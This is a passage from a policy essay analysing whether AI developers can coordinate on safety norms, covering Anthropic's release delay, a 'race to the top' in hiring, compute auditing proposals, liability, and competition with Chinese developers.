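In the worked example, a developer that acts alone must either have strong conviction or expect to lose less than it seems. The estimate of two to three days supports the second explanation, because if Anthropic's research hardly slows, the company gives up little of its technical lead. It may still lose sales, because customers will probably get the next model later, and six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months. The six-week delay is therefore some evidence of conviction, but less than its length suggests.

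Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news (Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). One morning's trading proves little, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors always punish restraint. They may worry more about a slowdown of the whole industry, which Amodei had called for when AI shares fell in September.

#### Did anyone follow?

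No rival appears to have announced a matching delay by early December. OpenAI came closest, publishing an essay on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. A developer in the fourth case would make this kind of offer to act together.

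Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back, but neither company's delay seems to have caused the other's. OpenAI slowed its training before Amodei's first essay, after an incident of its own. Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft supported the general idea in September without announcing a comparable sacrifice.

A rival matched the step with low k and t within a day, while nobody copied the more demanding step in its first week. We would expect this from the worked example, though a week is a short time to reschedule a training run.

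Outsiders also cannot easily see whether a developer has slowed down. Larsen and Dean propose that each company regularly disclose how it divides its computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their illustration, a developer spends 64 per cent of its computing power on improving capabilities and 19 per cent on serving customers. If capabilities work were capped, much of its share would move to serving customers, where it could earn the company money. Auditing would make it harder to exceed the cap in secret, and the extra revenue would reduce the cost of slowing down. The proposal still needs someone to impose the cap, or enough trust for the companies to impose it on themselves.

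### The race to the top

Amodei thinks that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports sometimes seeing a similar effect with customers and the media.

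In the worked example, this makes k negative, because a developer gains by having the norm while its rivals do not. If k were −3 and breaking ranks brought no gain, a developer with no conviction would adopt the norm alone. The advantage would disappear as the others adopted the norm, but by then it would have spread.

Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's strategy, so his account needs support from elsewhere. OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators fits the account, and so does how soon OpenAI published a safety framework after Anthropic did. Interviews with recruiters at rival companies would be better evidence, since recruiters could say whether candidates' reasons had changed anything.

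Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the practice but doubts that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Anthropic influences its rivals most when it is in the lead, but staying there requires building more powerful models, which makes the others hurry. Amodei admits this tension. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If so, a rival that copied the practice would be responding to a preference that hardly exists.

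Other industries offer some encouragement. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not usually compete by skimping on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers have made failures expensive for the company responsible. Insurers can also give companies a financial reason to be safe, as the nuclear utilities' mutual insurer did by charging the best-run plants less.

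These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and the worst harms would fall mainly on people who never bought it. Courts can make a company pay for damage only up to what it owns, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer or insurer could cover. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but doubt it is enough on its own.

Markets reward some kinds of safety more than others. A business will pay for an agent that does not delete its files, so competition should help spread the norm of building such agents. The same business gains little when a developer postpones its next model, and may buy from a rival instead. A race to the top, in which developers compete to be safer, is most plausible for practices that recruits and customers can see and benefit from, but competition did not much threaten most of those practices.

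### Rivalry with Chinese developers

Chinese developers are the hardest case, because most of what might hold American companies to an agreement is missing. American courts and regulators have little power over Chinese developers, who also compete less with American companies for recruits and probably care more about their own government's approval than about OpenAI's. Enmity is also higher. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and an American developer that believes this will see losing to a Chinese developer as far worse than losing to another American one.

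If one of the six developers in the worked example is Chinese and never adopts the norm, at most four of each other developer's five rivals will follow it. In the fourth case that is too few, and the norm collapses. But the example assumes that every rival would take the same amount of business, and one that is well behind should take less. If the others lost half as much business to this holdout, the balance for each would be 7.8 against 7.6, and they would keep the norm.

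Much therefore depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when the teams know one another's skill, only the gap between first and second place matters. A leading American company is therefore probably under most pressure from another American company. If American developers could bind one another to a safety norm, their nearest unbound rival would be further behind, and they could all be more cautious. A lead three times as long would leave them safer even if they dreaded a Chinese victory twice as much as a domestic rival's.

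On this reasoning, competition with China is a weak reason to refuse a six-week delay if the other American companies join it, but a better reason to refuse a long one. Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the usual American lead, so his plan relies partly on export controls to hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and has room to take reasonable precautions.

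Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The disagreement is mainly about how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe. If a year of careful work would remove most of the risk, American companies might manage it among themselves with help from their government, but they could not if it would take ten years.

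Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI systems improve their own successors. k and t follow roughly the same order. Neither country gives up much by refusing to help terrorists, but a country that secretly broke a speed limit might gain a decisive lead.

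He argues that even a speed limit would give up little strategic advantage if it meant going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. The comparison is weaker on verification, because states could count missile silos by satellite but cannot use satellites to tell whether a data centre is serving customers or training a successor model.

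Neither government took up the call to slow down in September, according to Parekh, and ABC News reports that the White House does not want to lose the country's edge over China. Since then, the United States has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline does not require either side to slow down, so competition should not harm it much. It could also give officials from both countries regular contact, though much less than the ambassadors in Brussels have.

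Trying to hold back rival developers may make it harder to persuade them to adopt safety norms. Checkel's conditions for persuasion include that the audience respects the persuader, and that the persuader argues seriously and doesn't make demands. Chinese developers may find it hard to take safety advice from companies that lobby to limit their supply of chips. But without those limits, the American lead might shrink, and American developers would have less time to be careful.

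Lifland would try to find out directly whether China would join a slowdown. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. A unilateral pause would use up some of the American lead while negotiators learned whether China wanted an agreement, and with a lead of 6 to 12 months, they would have to find out quickly.
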